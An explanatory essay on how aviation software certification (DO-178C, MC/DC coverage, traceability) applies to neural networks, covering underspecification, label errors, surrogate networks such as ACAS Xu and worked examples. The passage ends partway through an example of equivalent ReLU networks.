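# Neural networks and the certification concepts of specification validity, understandability and correctness

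## What software certification asks for and what a neural network is

Software certification is the procedure by which a public authority accepts that the software in an aircraft, a car or another dangerous machine is fit to use. In civil aviation, developers mostly follow DO-178C, a guidance document published in 2011 by the standards body RTCA and its European counterpart, EUROCAE. In *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepts DO-178C as one means of showing compliance but allows others. Developers who choose DO-178C must follow every part of it that applies.

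Engineers designed DO-178C for code that people write line by line. An artificial neural network's behaviour comes instead from a large set of numbers that an optimisation procedure has fitted to example data. Developers want such networks for tasks that hand-written algorithms do badly. *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (Gariel, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of spotting other aircraft in camera images, where light and weather vary so much that a trained network often does far better than explicit rules.

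In *Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications*, Cheng, Diehl and colleagues (2017) reduced certification to three concerns: whether the specification is the right one, whether people can understand the implementation, and whether the implementation meets the specification. They argued that neural networks cause problems for all three. Judging that argument requires some knowledge of how certification works and what is inside a network.

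### Why regulators look at the process

Running many copies of the most critical software and counting the failures cannot show that it is reliable enough, because the test would take too long. Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, did the calculation in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Software does not wear out. Its faults are present from the start, and a fault causes a failure only when an input triggers it. Suppose the target is a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight, and failures arrive at a constant rate. The mean time to failure is then 10 / −ln(1 − 10⁻⁹), or about 10¹⁰ hours. A single test unit would take about 1.14 million years on average to fail once. With ten thousand units running in parallel, the expected wait is still 114 years, and one observed failure gives a very poor estimate of the failure rate.

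Engineers can record how the failure rate falls as they fix bugs and project the curve forward, but this does not make the method practical. Butler and Finelli did this with data from an earlier experiment and found that, for one of the programs, the developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target. The last bug alone would take about 340,000 years of real-time running to appear. The argument applies only to such extreme targets. If a system may fail once in 10,000 hours, a single unit should fail after a little over a year of running, which is short enough for a test campaign.

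Regulators therefore ask how developers made the software as well as how it performed. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) describes the aim as building quality in at each step of development, because testing it in at the end is impractical. For this reason, the guidance consists of objectives for each stage, activities that would meet them, and descriptions of the evidence a developer should keep.

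*Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a NASA study that reconstructed the argument implicit in DO-178C, shows how much of the standard concerns the development process. It separates a main argument, about the software itself, from a "confidence argument" about whether anyone should trust the evidence for the main argument. Planning, configuration management, quality assurance and checks on the verification results all belong to the confidence argument, and so does every objective that separates the most demanding level of software from the level just below. Holloway and Graydon also found that DO-178C and its supporting material seldom explain why a given set of objectives should be enough. If a developer cannot meet some objective for a neural network, there is therefore often no written rationale from which to work out what could replace it.

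### From a requirement to a tested line of code

Work under DO-178C starts from system requirements, which describe what the aircraft system must do. Developers refine the ones assigned to software into high-level requirements, which state what the software must do. From these they derive a software architecture and low-level requirements, which are detailed enough for a programmer to write source code without further information. A compiler then turns the source code into the executable code that runs on board. Less critical software needs fewer of these steps, because objectives for low-level requirements begin only at the third of the five levels described below.

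An invented example shows the chain at work. A system requirement might be that the crew must learn of any threat to the fuel supply. A high-level requirement might then be that the software lights a warning when fuel runs low or a fuel pump fails. The low-level requirement, with the label LLR-17, names the variables, and the programmer writes one line of Ada, a language common in avionics:

```
Warn := Fuel_Low or Pump_Failed;   -- LLR-17
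```

The tag at the end of the line is a trace, a recorded link between two products of development. Traces also join LLR-17 to its high-level requirement and to the tests that check it. As Gariel and colleagues put it, developers trace every line of code to a requirement and every requirement to code. By following the traces in both directions, a reviewer can confirm that nobody forgot a requirement and that each line of code is there for a reason.

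In this chain, verification checks that each product agrees with the one above it, while validation checks that engineers are building the right system. Suppose that a leak also threatens the fuel supply and nobody thought to require a warning for it. The line above then passes every verification step, but the crew gets no warning of the leak. DO-178C covers mainly verification. Holloway and Graydon observe that its whole argument depends on sound system requirements and on a safety assessment, both of which come from a separate process.

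Tests come from the requirements, and this leaves open how many tests are enough. Engineers answer by measuring coverage, the share of the code's structure that the tests have exercised. Statement coverage means that the tests have run every statement. Decision coverage means that every decision, such as the `or` expression above, has come out both true and false. The strictest measure in DO-178C is modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), for which the tests must show that each condition in a decision independently affects the outcome. The fuel warning has two conditions, and three tests suffice:

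| Test | Fuel_Low | Pump_Failed | Warn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | false | true |
| 2 | false | true | true |
| 3 | false | false | false |

Only `Fuel_Low` changes between tests 1 and 3, and the outcome changes with it. The same is true of `Pump_Failed` between tests 2 and 3. Hayhurst and colleagues use the same pattern to show what weaker measures miss. Tests 1 and 3 alone achieve decision coverage, but a program that left out `Pump_Failed` would also pass them. A program with `and` in place of `or` would pass a pair of tests, one with both conditions true and one with both false.

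MC/DC is attractive because a decision with n conditions generally needs at least n + 1 tests, whereas trying every combination needs 2ⁿ. For 36 independent conditions, the minimum is 37 tests instead of roughly 69 billion, and running all 69 billion would take almost 22 years at a hundred tests a second. Expressions that large are rare. Hayhurst and colleagues reproduce a count of some 20,000 logical expressions across five airborne units, in which about four-fifths had a single condition and two had 36 or more.

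Engineers use coverage to evaluate tests, not to write them. They write the tests from the requirements, run them, and then check which code the tests did not execute. Unexecuted code points to a missing test, a missing requirement, or a function that nobody asked for.

How much of this a developer must do depends on the harm a failure could cause. The system safety process classifies the possible failures and assigns the software a design assurance level (DAL), from A for the most severe failures to E for those with no safety effect.

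| DAL | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives in DO-178C | Coverage of code structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | Statement, decision and MC/DC |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | Statement and decision |
| C | Major | 62 | Statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | None |
| E | No safety effect | 0 | None |

### What a neural network is

A layered neural network is a chain of simple calculations on lists of numbers. One layer computes

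y = ReLU(Wx + b)

Here x is the list of inputs, W is a table of numbers called weights, b is a list of numbers called biases, and y is the output. ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, is the function max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Each row of W, with its bias, makes up one neuron. A neuron with weights 0.5 and −2 and bias 0.3 that receives the inputs 2 and 1 computes 0.5 × 2 − 2 × 1 + 0.3 = −0.7, so it outputs 0 and engineers call it "off". If the second input drops to 0.2, the sum becomes 0.9 and the neuron outputs 0.9.

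The output of one layer becomes the input of the next, and the last layer usually omits the ReLU so that the result can be any number. Other functions can replace ReLU, but it is among the most common. It matters for testing because, as Cheng and colleagues point out, every ReLU neuron contains an if-then-else, with the calculation taking one of two branches depending on the sign of the sum.

Nobody chooses the weights one by one. Developers collect examples, each consisting of an input xᵢ and the output tᵢ that they want for it, and define a loss, a single number for how far the network f is from those outputs. A typical loss is the average squared error over N examples:

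L = (1/N) Σ ‖f(xᵢ) − tᵢ‖²

Training starts from random weights and lowers L in many small steps. At each step, the training program calculates how a slight change in each weight w would affect L, then replaces w with w − η ∂L/∂w, where η is a small step size. Developers choose the number of layers, the data, the loss and the step size, but the training procedure sets the weights.

Training can stop before the product goes into service, which helps with certification. Gariel and colleagues assume a network whose weights stay fixed in flight and whose calculations are deterministic, so the same input always gives the same output. If training is also deterministic, the output depends only on the training code, the starting weights, the training data, the code that runs the finished network, and the current input. A developer can archive the first four. Such a network is a definite mathematical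 function, and a developer can inspect every part of it.

Every weight in a neural network can be inspected, and a person with a calculator and enough time could reproduce any output, so it can be misleading when engineers call the network a black box. But the individual weights have no stated purpose. When a reviewer asks why `Pump_Failed` appears in the fuel warning, they can follow the tag to LLR-17 and from there up to the safety of the fuel supply. The only explanation for a weight of 0.37 in the third layer is that this value, together with all the others, gave a low loss on the training data.

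Larger networks make this problem worse, but small ones have it too. A first layer of ten neurons with 84 inputs has 840 weights and 10 biases, few enough to print on a couple of pages, but the printout would still contain no reasons. Gariel and colleagues describe networks with millions to billions of parameters (weights and biases). They note that these parameters matter at least as much as the code that runs the network. That code is ordinary software, mostly multiplication and addition, and a developer can trace it in the usual way.

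### The three concepts

Cheng and colleagues set out the existing practice for each of their three concepts beside the change they propose for neural networks:

| Concept | Existing practice | Proposed adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Implementation understandability | Fine-grained traceability from specification to code | Add fine-grained traceability from neurons to features |
| Implementation correctness | Verification by testing, with coverage criteria such as MC/DC | Drop coverage criteria such as MC/DC; add formal analysis against safety properties |
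| Specification validity | Validation by prototyping, design-time analysis, and validity and acceptance tests | Add validation of the data as a new type of specification |

In the first row, a feature is a property of the input that a neuron responds to. Linking each neuron to the conditions that switch it on would give a reviewer something to follow in place of the requirement tag. Formal analysis means proving mathematically that a property holds for every input in some range, instead of checking selected inputs. Cheng and colleagues want only "best effort" assurance from it, against whatever rules people have managed to write down, such as traffic rules, and they accept that those rules are partly incomplete. The rest of the specification is implicit in the training examples, so under the last row developers would have to check, for instance, that the training data for a driving function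 contain no risky driving.

Only the correctness row removes anything from existing practice. The paper is a short proposal with one case study, a network that suggests lane changes on a highway. It contains no argument that the additions together would give as much assurance as the practices they replace or supplement.

The three concepts are Cheng and colleagues' own summary of what they call the "underlying intention" of certification. They are not the wording of any one standard, and they do not correspond exactly to DO-178C. Specification validity belongs largely to the system process, which comes before DO-178C. DO-178C does include traceability, but Holloway and Graydon's reconstruction lists it with compliance and consistency as grounds for believing that high-level requirements correctly refine the system requirements. On that reading, a trace is evidence for correctness, and strong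 enough evidence of another kind might make up for its absence. Cheng and colleagues treat understandability as separate from correctness, and on their view a reviewer who had a proof that the network obeyed its safety rules would still need some account of what its neurons are for.

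## Specification validity when data replace written requirements

Engineers validate a written specification by showing it, or something built from it, to people who know what the system is for. Cheng and colleagues list reviews, prototypes and acceptance tests as ways to do this. A pilot who reads the requirement for the fuel warning can notice, without seeing any code, that it leaves out leaks, because that one sentence sets the rule for every flight.

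The specification for a network that detects pedestrians may be a single written line and a folder of images in which annotators have drawn boxes around people. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer describe the same change in aviation in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, where the intended behaviour emerges from training instead of from "shall" statements. Prototypes and acceptance tests still work, since they need only a running system. Reviews become much less effective, because a reviewer can look through a hundred thousand images without noticing that none of them shows a wheelchair user at night. Even a reviewer who notices the gap cannot tell from the images how the network will handle such a case.

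A missing specification undermines verification and testing as well as validation, because engineers need something to check an implementation against. In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, Salay and Czarnecki (2018) examined the methods recommended by ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles. They weighted each method by how strongly the standard recommends it and assessed which ones engineers could still apply without a specification. With this weighting, about half remained usable for both verification and testing, even assuming that people could read the implementation.

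### Why examples leave the behaviour open

The argument against using data as a specification has three premises: the function has no complete written definition, examples fix its output for only finitely many inputs, and many different functions fit the same examples. If all three hold, the examples do not determine the network's output for any other input.

Salay and Czarnecki defend the first premise with the example of a pedestrian. Anything with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, properly connected and standing up, is very likely a pedestrian, while anything eight feet tall or more very likely is not. These conditions do not settle whether to count a wheelchair user, a person with one arm or a person whose head is behind a parked van. Translating the conditions into formal logic does not help, because "leg" and "torso" then need definitions that are just as hard to write. Developers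 can sometimes avoid the problem by setting a broader requirement. "Detect all obstacles within ten metres" covers pedestrians too, and engineers can specify it precisely and program it with radar, lidar and ordinary signal processing. The broader requirement is not enough if the car cannot avoid hitting one of two obstacles and must identify which one is a person.

The second premise is hard to dispute, because a specification can cover an infinite set of inputs in one sentence, while a training set is a finite list of examples. Salay and Czarnecki add that the training set may not be representative, and that it tends to contain few dangerous situations because they are rare on the road.

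An invented example shows the third premise at work. A network receives the distance d to an obstacle in metres and outputs a brake command between 0 and 1. Developers supply five samples, at 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40 metres. Here are two functions that fit them:

A(d) = 0.025 × ReLU(40 − d)

B(d) = A(d) − 0.075 × ReLU(d − 20) + 0.15 × ReLU(d − 25) − 0.075 × ReLU(d − 30)

| Distance (m) | 0 | 10 | 20 | 25 (no sample) | 30 | 40 |
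|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.375 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| B | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.00 |

Both functions have a loss of zero, so the loss gives no basis for choosing between them in training. B needs only three more neurons than A, and with B the car does not brake for an obstacle 25 metres away.

When a network has only one input, the gap is easy to close. A sample at 25 metres would rule out B, and so would a written rule that the brake command may change by at most 0.05 per metre, since B falls by 0.1 per metre between 20 and 25 metres. But the lane-change network in Cheng and colleagues' case study has 84 inputs. Covering every combination of just two values per input would take 2⁸⁴ samples, or about 2 × 10²⁵, and a network that takes camera images has far more inputs.

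None of this shows that real networks behave like B. Training does not pick at random from all the functions that fit the data, and networks would be useless if it did. How much the freedom matters depends on how much the functions produced by ordinary training differ from one another.

### Equal test scores, different behaviour

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training pipeline underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data, which come from the same source as the training data but are not used in training. To measure this, they trained the same model many times and changed only something arbitrary, usually the random seed that determines the program's random numbers. They confirmed that the copies scored nearly the same on held-out data, then ran stress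 tests on behaviour that this score does not cover.

One experiment used ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, and 30 copies of BiT, a larger model that had already been trained on a much bigger dataset. The stress tests included artificially degraded versions of the test photographs and ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings and arrangements. The table gives average accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

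| Model | Standard test | Pixelated | Altered contrast | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75.9 (0.1) | 19.7 (2.4) | 9.1 (0.8) | 25.9 (0.2) |
| BiT | 86.2 (0.1) | 55.5 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) | 52.0 (0.5) |

On pixelated images, the scores of a good and a bad copy of ResNet-50 could easily differ by five points, although their scores on the standard test were nearly the same. The standard score was also almost useless for predicting which copies would do well on degraded images. Even on the ordinary test photographs, two copies gave different answers 16 per cent of the time, and on ObjectNet they disagreed on about half the images.

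The 50 copies failed in different ways because the training data were consistent with more than one behavior, and the random seed determined which one each copy learned. If bad data alone had caused the failures, all 50 copies should have learned the same wrong behavior and failed in the same way.

D'Amour and colleagues found the effect in medicine as well. They trained ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina and tested them on a type of camera that was not in the training data. The copies' performance varied more on the new camera than on the standard test. Two of them gave similarly reliable probabilities for every familiar camera, but the reliability of their probabilities differed clearly on the new one. This evidence is more limited, with only ten models and 287 images from the new camera.

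A better model of the problem would not necessarily help, as their simplest example shows. They generated an artificial epidemic from a standard set of equations and then fitted the same equations to its early weeks, so the form of the model was right. The unknowns were β, the rate at which an infected person infects others, and D, the number of days a person stays infectious. Early in an epidemic almost everyone is still susceptible, and infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, so the early data determine only that difference. For instance, β = 0.5 with D = 4 and β = 0.3 with D = 20 both give growth of 0.25 per day, but about 15 per cent of the population is infected at the peak in the first case and about 53 per cent in the second. Epidemiologists deal with this by using outside knowledge, such as how long patients carry the virus.

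These experiments show that a developer cannot tell from a good score on held-out data which behaviours the data have fixed. Not every behaviour varies; accuracy on brightened images, for example, hardly differed between copies of either model. The image models date from 2020, but more recent researchers treat the phenomenon as established and study how to deal with it. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) examines claims that one medical-imaging model beats another. An earlier analysis, which did not allow for differences between seeds, had found a more than 5 per cent probability of a false claim in 86 per cent of the classification papers it covered. Simulations that included those differences raised the amount of evidence needed, although the researchers describe this work as preliminary. *Same Error, Different Function* (2026) covers financial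 forecasting, where the data contain so little signal that many settings of the weights reach almost the same loss. The choice of optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights, then acts as a hidden assumption about the function.

Other researchers try to supply what the data leave out. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025) adds clinicians' practical experience to a prostate cancer prediction model and examines the effect at different degrees of underspecification. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) formally describes the smallest stress test that can decide between two models that fit the same observations.

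Disagreement between models can also point to gaps in a written specification. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) examines the documents in which AI companies set out how their chatbots should behave. The researchers generated more than 300,000 scenarios in which two values conflict and collected answers from twelve leading language models. Violations of the written specification were 5 to 13 times as common in scenarios where the models disagreed strongly. The documents contained contradictions and ambiguous passages. A reader who finds a contradiction in a text can identify the sentences responsible and rewrite them, but a specification that consists of images has no such sentences to correct.

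### When the labels are wrong

The discussion so far has assumed that the examples are correct. If a label is wrong, the data specify the wrong behaviour, and a network that learns that behaviour still meets its specification.

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for label errors in ten widely used image, text and audio datasets. They concentrated on test labels, which matter most here because the test set serves as an acceptance test. Their program flagged examples where a trained model's predictions conflicted with the label. Five paid online workers then reviewed each flagged example, except in the two largest datasets, where only a sample was reviewed. The researchers counted a label as wrong if fewer than three of the five workers agreed with it.

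On average, at least 3.3 per cent of labels were wrong. The rate ran from 0.15 per cent for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to about 10 per cent for QuickDraw, a collection of quick sketches. The program flagged 5,440 of ImageNet's 50,000 test photographs, and the workers confirmed errors in 2,916, about 6 per cent of the test set. Experts later examined a sample that included unflagged photographs and found problems in 16 per cent of those, which brings the estimate for ImageNet close to 20 per cent.

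Careless annotation does not explain many of these errors. Of the 2,916 confirmed errors, 1,428 had an alternative label on which most of the workers agreed. In 597 cases both labels fitted the picture, in 293 neither did, and in the rest the workers reached no majority. Among the problems that the experts found in unflagged photographs, more than half were pictures to which both labels applied. ImageNet asks for one label per photograph, but many photographs show more than one thing. This fault is in the labelling task itself, so more careful annotators would not remove it.

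If 3.3 per cent of the labels in a test set are wrong, a perfect network scores 96.7 per cent, so developers cannot use that set to show an error rate below 1 per cent. A network that has learned the annotators' habits, including their mistakes, can score higher than the perfect one. Northcutt and colleagues found signs of this when they ranked 34 image classifiers on the ImageNet photographs whose wrong labels had a clear correction. NASNet, a large model, fell from first on the original labels to 29th on the corrected ones, while the small ResNet-18 rose from last to first.

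This reversal may overstate the problem. Northcutt and colleagues used a ResNet-50 to find the suspect photographs and offered the workers that model's best guess as the alternative label, which may favour closely related models. Correcting the labels left the ranking on the whole test set largely unchanged. They calculate that ResNet-18 would overtake ResNet-50 only if the share of correctable errors rose from about 3 per cent to 9 per cent. A company's own data could well contain that many correctable errors, since few companies curate their data as carefully as the makers of a famous benchmark.

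### When a complete target already exists

Some networks are surrogates, meaning they replace a function that already exists in another form, so they have a complete target to copy. For example, the designers of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, computed its advice in advance and stored it in large numerical tables. Engineers later trained networks to reproduce the tables in much less memory.

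*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) describes how such a network takes five measurements, including the distance to the other aircraft, angles and speeds, and selects one of five advisories: strong left, weak left, strong right, weak right or "clear of conflict". Engineers can check any doubtful answer against the tables. They need a rule for values between entries, such as using the nearest entry, but they can write that rule down. They can also generate as many training examples as they like, all labelled correctly according to the tables. Checking the entry for 25 metres would rule out a function like B in the braking example.

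The first premise is therefore false for ACAS Xu, so the argument fails. Engineers still have to ask whether the tables contain good advice, but that question existed before anyone trained a network, and it suits traditional methods such as simulating encounters and writing rules in plain language. The designers of the collision-avoidance software wrote nine such rules, which researchers now use to test tools that prove facts about networks. One rule forbids the advice "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. A pilot can judge whether this is sensible without knowing anything about neural networks.

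Rules of this kind are possible because each input is a named quantity. An image network receives pixels, and Cordeiro and colleagues explain that there is usually no precise mathematical definition of the images it will process in operation. Proofs about such networks therefore often cover only small regions around each training image.

Bezzecchi and colleagues describe another surrogate, a compact network from the avionics company Collins Aerospace that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots. It replaces an algorithm that needed a lot of computing power. As with ACAS Xu, engineers can run the original algorithm to see what the network's answer should have been.

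This contrast supports Aravantinos and Diehl's view in *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks* (2018). They argue that developers who use a network generally cannot refine its high-level requirement into low-level ones. If they could, they would divide the problem into parts and program each part by hand. Developers turn to networks because such attempts have failed, as they did for decades in computer vision. On this view, the specification is missing because of the functions people give to networks, not because of networks as such.

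For specification validity, this seems mostly right. A team writing a pedestrian detector by hand would also lack a complete definition of a pedestrian. But Aravantinos and Diehl overstate how neatly the cases divide, since developers also choose networks to save memory or computing time, as with ACAS Xu and the Collins network. The distinction matters for policy because Salay and Czarnecki propose that developers should have to program any safety requirement they can specify completely, and use machine learning only for the rest. This rule would exclude the surrogates, for which the specification problem is mildest.

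A neural network does, however, make validity harder to review. The hand-written detector would contain its programmers' guesses about wheelchairs and hidden heads as lines of code, which a reviewer could read and object to. A trained network also contains an answer for every such case, but nobody wrote it and nobody can find it by reading the weights. Low-level requirements are supposed to be all that a programmer needs, so Aravantinos and Diehl look for the information that is enough to produce the trained network. They arrive at the training data, the architecture and the full training configuration, including the random seed. By that reasoning the seed is part of the specification. D'Amour and colleagues found that the seed can affect behaviour that matters, yet no reviewer could say whether one seed is more valid than another.

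### What the proposed remedies leave unvalidated

Cheng and colleagues propose validating the training data, and they tested this remedy in a lane-change case study. They checked that the data never showed the car moving towards a lane where another vehicle was alongside, then trained several networks of different sizes on those data and analysed them mathematically. Some of the networks still did not meet the safety limit on sideways speed in that situation. Validation can remove bad examples, but it does not constrain how a network behaves in situations that fall between the remaining ones. If it removes every risky situation, it may also leave the network with no example of how to get out of one.

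Salay and Czarnecki propose that developers write requirements for the dataset and also the strongest partial specification they can, consisting of constraints that every input and output must satisfy. For example, a pedestrian who moves to another part of the image is still a pedestrian. Unlike examples, such constraints also apply to inputs that nobody collected. Developers can use them to generate data, guide training and check the network's output while it runs. Any behaviour that developers cannot express as a constraint is still specified only by the examples.

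Developers can also narrow the range of inputs the network must handle. An operational design domain (ODD) states the conditions in which a system is meant to operate, such as certain road types, speeds and weather. An ODD for the retina model could list the approved cameras, which would exclude the unfamiliar one. This makes the limits of the specification explicit, and aviation regulators now ask for data that cover the intended domain. An ODD works only if the system can detect when it has left the domain. For *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems*, Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues (2023) interviewed practitioners in the car industry, who often rely on ODDs and scenarios because they find it hard to write requirements for perception in advance. The difficulties they reported included recognising when a vehicle is leaving its ODD, describing rare cases, and specifying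 data and annotations. An ODD also does not determine a single output for each input within the domain. The copies of ResNet-50 disagreed on 16 per cent of ordinary photographs, even though they had trained on images of that kind.

Aravantinos and Diehl propose to describe the inside of the domain in more detail. Suppose a requirement is "recognize obstacles in urban context". Every image in the dataset is urban, so linking each one to this requirement explains nothing. They would insert a "domain coverage model" between the requirement and the data, which divides "urban" into one-way streets, roundabouts and so on. Developers then link each image to the part of the model that it illustrates. A part with no images reveals a gap in the data, and a part with very many is probably too coarse to be useful. To write the model, people must also decide, for example, whether a motorway inside the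 city limits counts as urban. Making these decisions is validation in the traditional sense, because they are expressed in words that a reviewer can dispute.

Aravantinos and Diehl accept that developers may not know how fine the divisions should be until they have some data. Finer divisions also quickly increase the number of combinations. Ten properties of a scene with four possible values each give more than a million combinations, most of which would contain no images. A conference on computer safety rejected the paper in 2019, and Aravantinos and Diehl printed the reviews at the end of it. One reviewer objected that the model gives no confidence that a trained network will meet its high-level requirement. Another thought that the model looked much like existing descriptions of operating conditions. The first objection is more serious, because the model can show that the dataset contains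 roundabouts but not what the network has learned from them. The model also covers only the properties that somebody thought to list.

Requirements for vision systems could also come from people, who can recognise a pedestrian without being able to define one. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, used human performance to write requirements that a computer can check. If a change to an image does not affect human performance, it should not affect the network's performance either.

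To find out which image changes people tolerate, Hu and colleagues first measured how large a change looks. They defined visual change as 1 minus the score from an existing formula for visual quality, in which 1 means as good as the original. Changes that people cannot see, or that improve the image, count as 0. About 2,000 online participants then saw images for a fifth of a second each and decided whether each one showed a car. Some images were originals, and others had one of eight alterations, such as frost, blur or a different brightness. For each alteration, Hu and colleagues looked for the visual change at which human accuracy drops significantly, which was 0.84 for frost. The resulting requirement is that the network must be at least as accurate on frosted images with a visual change of up to 0.84 as on the originals.

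This improves on the usual robustness tests, most of which involve changes too small for people to notice. It is also demanding, because the network passes only if there is 95 per cent confidence that it meets the requirement. When Hu and colleagues tested ResNet-50 on images with added noise, the estimated loss of accuracy was 0.45 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 0.61. The upper confidence limit was therefore 0.45 + 1.645 × 0.61, or about 1.5 points, and the network failed because that limit was above zero.

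The requirement is relative, though, so a bad network can pass. In an example from Hu and colleagues, a classifier meets the requirement by getting one in three images right both before and after a change in brightness. Somebody still has to decide how accurate the network must be on clear images, and against whose labels. Accuracy is also an average, so a network could do worse on wheelchair users in frost, make up for it elsewhere and pass. The thresholds hold only for one task and one kind of image. With CIFAR-10, a set of much smaller pictures, the limit for frost was 0.61 instead of 0.84, so a new camera or type of scene may require a new experiment. The method covers only alterations of existing pictures, so it gives no requirement for an object that is missing from the test images.

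## Implementation understandability and the loss of requirement-to-code traceability

Even when a network has a complete and valid specification, as the ACAS Xu networks do in their tables, a reviewer will want to know why each part of the network is there. In ordinary software, reviewers learn this by tracing the code to the requirements. Cheng and colleagues argued that layers of neurons make such tracing difficult, but they gave the point only two sentences, so most of the reasoning has to come from other work.

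### What traces are for

Traces are often short comments that an engineer types by hand, like the tag `-- LLR-17` beside the fuel warning. Aravantinos and Diehl regard traces as a practical substitute for a full argument that the code belongs there. Engineers who must name a requirement for every piece of code have to think about why they wrote it. If they cannot name one, the code may be unnecessary or do something that nobody wanted. Similarly, a requirement with no code traced to it has probably been overlooked.

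Suppose the fuel software contained a second line:

```
Warn := Fuel_Low or Pump_Failed;             -- LLR-17
if Ground_Test then Warn := False; end if;
```

A programmer added the line so that mechanics could silence the lamp during ground tests. It has no tag, so a reviewer asks about it. The developers can delete it as extraneous code or write a derived requirement, which is one that goes beyond the higher-level requirements. Pothon (2012), in *DO-178C/ED-12C versus DO-178B/ED-12B*, explains that developers must justify each derived requirement and send it to the people who assess system safety. One of them might point out that a switch stuck in the test position would silence the warning in flight.

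DO-178C does not prescribe a format for traces. For testing, traces link each requirement to its test cases, those cases to the procedures that execute them, and the procedures to their results, so a reviewer can check that every requirement was tested. How far the traces must reach depends on how critical the software is. Cleland-Huang, Rayadurgam and colleagues describe the same rule under the older DO-178B.

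Aravantinos and Diehl stress that DO-178C does not prescribe the order of the work, so engineers may even write the traces last. The traces have to show that the finished products are consistent with each other.

### Why trained networks break the chain

The argument that networks defeat tracing has four premises:

1. Engineers can trace code to a high-level requirement only through low-level requirements.
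2. To write low-level requirements, a person must first break the function into parts.
3. Developers use networks where nobody has managed to do this.
4. Training spreads each behaviour over many weights, and each weight contributes to many behaviours.

The first premise holds for most software. "Light a warning when fuel runs low or a pump fails" gives a reviewer little to compare with a line of code because it doesn't include the variables named in LLR-17. As an exception, DO-178C allows code to be written directly from a high-level requirement that is sufficiently detailed.

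The second premise, from Aravantinos and Diehl, is that engineers refine requirements and design the software architecture together, because they can give a component its own requirement only after deciding which components there will be. Someone writing a pedestrian detector by hand might plan one component that finds edges, another that groups edges into limbs, and a third that checks whether the limbs form a body. Each component would then have low-level requirements, and each line of code would trace to one of those requirements.

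The third premise is true of pedestrian detectors but false of surrogates. Engineers could write a short program that looks up ACAS Xu's advice in the tables and trace every line of it. The network that replaces the tables is still no easier to trace than a pedestrian detector, because it has no weight or group of weights set aside for any one table entry. The third premise therefore explains why nobody can write low-level requirements for vision, although traceability is lost even where the premise is false. Aravantinos and Diehl attribute the missing low-level requirements to the functions that people give to networks, but they also recognise that nobody can understand a trained network by inspecting it.

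The argument therefore depends mostly on the fourth premise, which the certification literature tends to assert without much proof. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022), in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, write that matching weights to functions "is assumed to be practically impossible". Aravantinos and Diehl say that interpreting the role of a particular neuron was impossible, at least when they were writing.

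The training procedure gives some reason to think that individual weights can't be traced to individual requirements. Each training step adjusts the weights to reduce the average loss over many examples. A weight's final value is its random starting value plus the sum of thousands of small corrections, and every example that switched on the weight's neuron could contribute to them. A programmer can fix a fault in how a program handles wheelchairs by editing the lines about wheelchairs, but a training step on a picture of a wheelchair user changes many of the same weights that pictures of cyclists changed earlier.

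This explains why no weight's history links it to one requirement, but the finished neurons may still have clear meanings. Cheng and colleagues assume that at least some do when they propose tracing neurons to features, and experiments are needed to test that assumption.

### One requirement, several sets of neurons

A small invented example shows how little a requirement determines about the neurons that meet it. The requirement is that the software outputs the higher of two temperature readings, a and b. Each of these networks has three neurons and meets it exactly:

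P(a, b) = ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b) − ReLU(−b)

Q(a, b) = ReLU(b − a) + ReLU(a) − ReLU(−a)

| a | b | Neurons in P | Output of P | Neurons in Q | Output of Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 2, 3, 0 | 2 + 3 − 0 = 5 | 0, 5, 0 | 0 + 5 − 0 = 5 |
| −4 | −1 | 0, 0, 1 | 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 | 3, 0, 4 | 3 + 0 − 4 = −1 |
| 2 | −3 | 5, 0, 3 | 5 + 0 − 3 = 2 | 0, 2, 0 | 0 + 2 − 0 = 2 |

In P, the last two neurons together contribute b to the output, because ReLU(b) − ReLU(−b) always equals b. The first neuron adds any excess of a over b. Q instead starts from a and adds any excess of b over a. With the first neuron disconnected, P always outputs b and Q always outputs a. The first neuron therefore has a different function in each network, but no test of the intact networks can distinguish them because they give the same output for every pair of readings.

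A third network meets the same requirement with four neurons:

R(a, b) = ½ReLU(a + b) − ½ReLU(−a − b) + ½ReLU(a − b) + ½ReLU(b − a)

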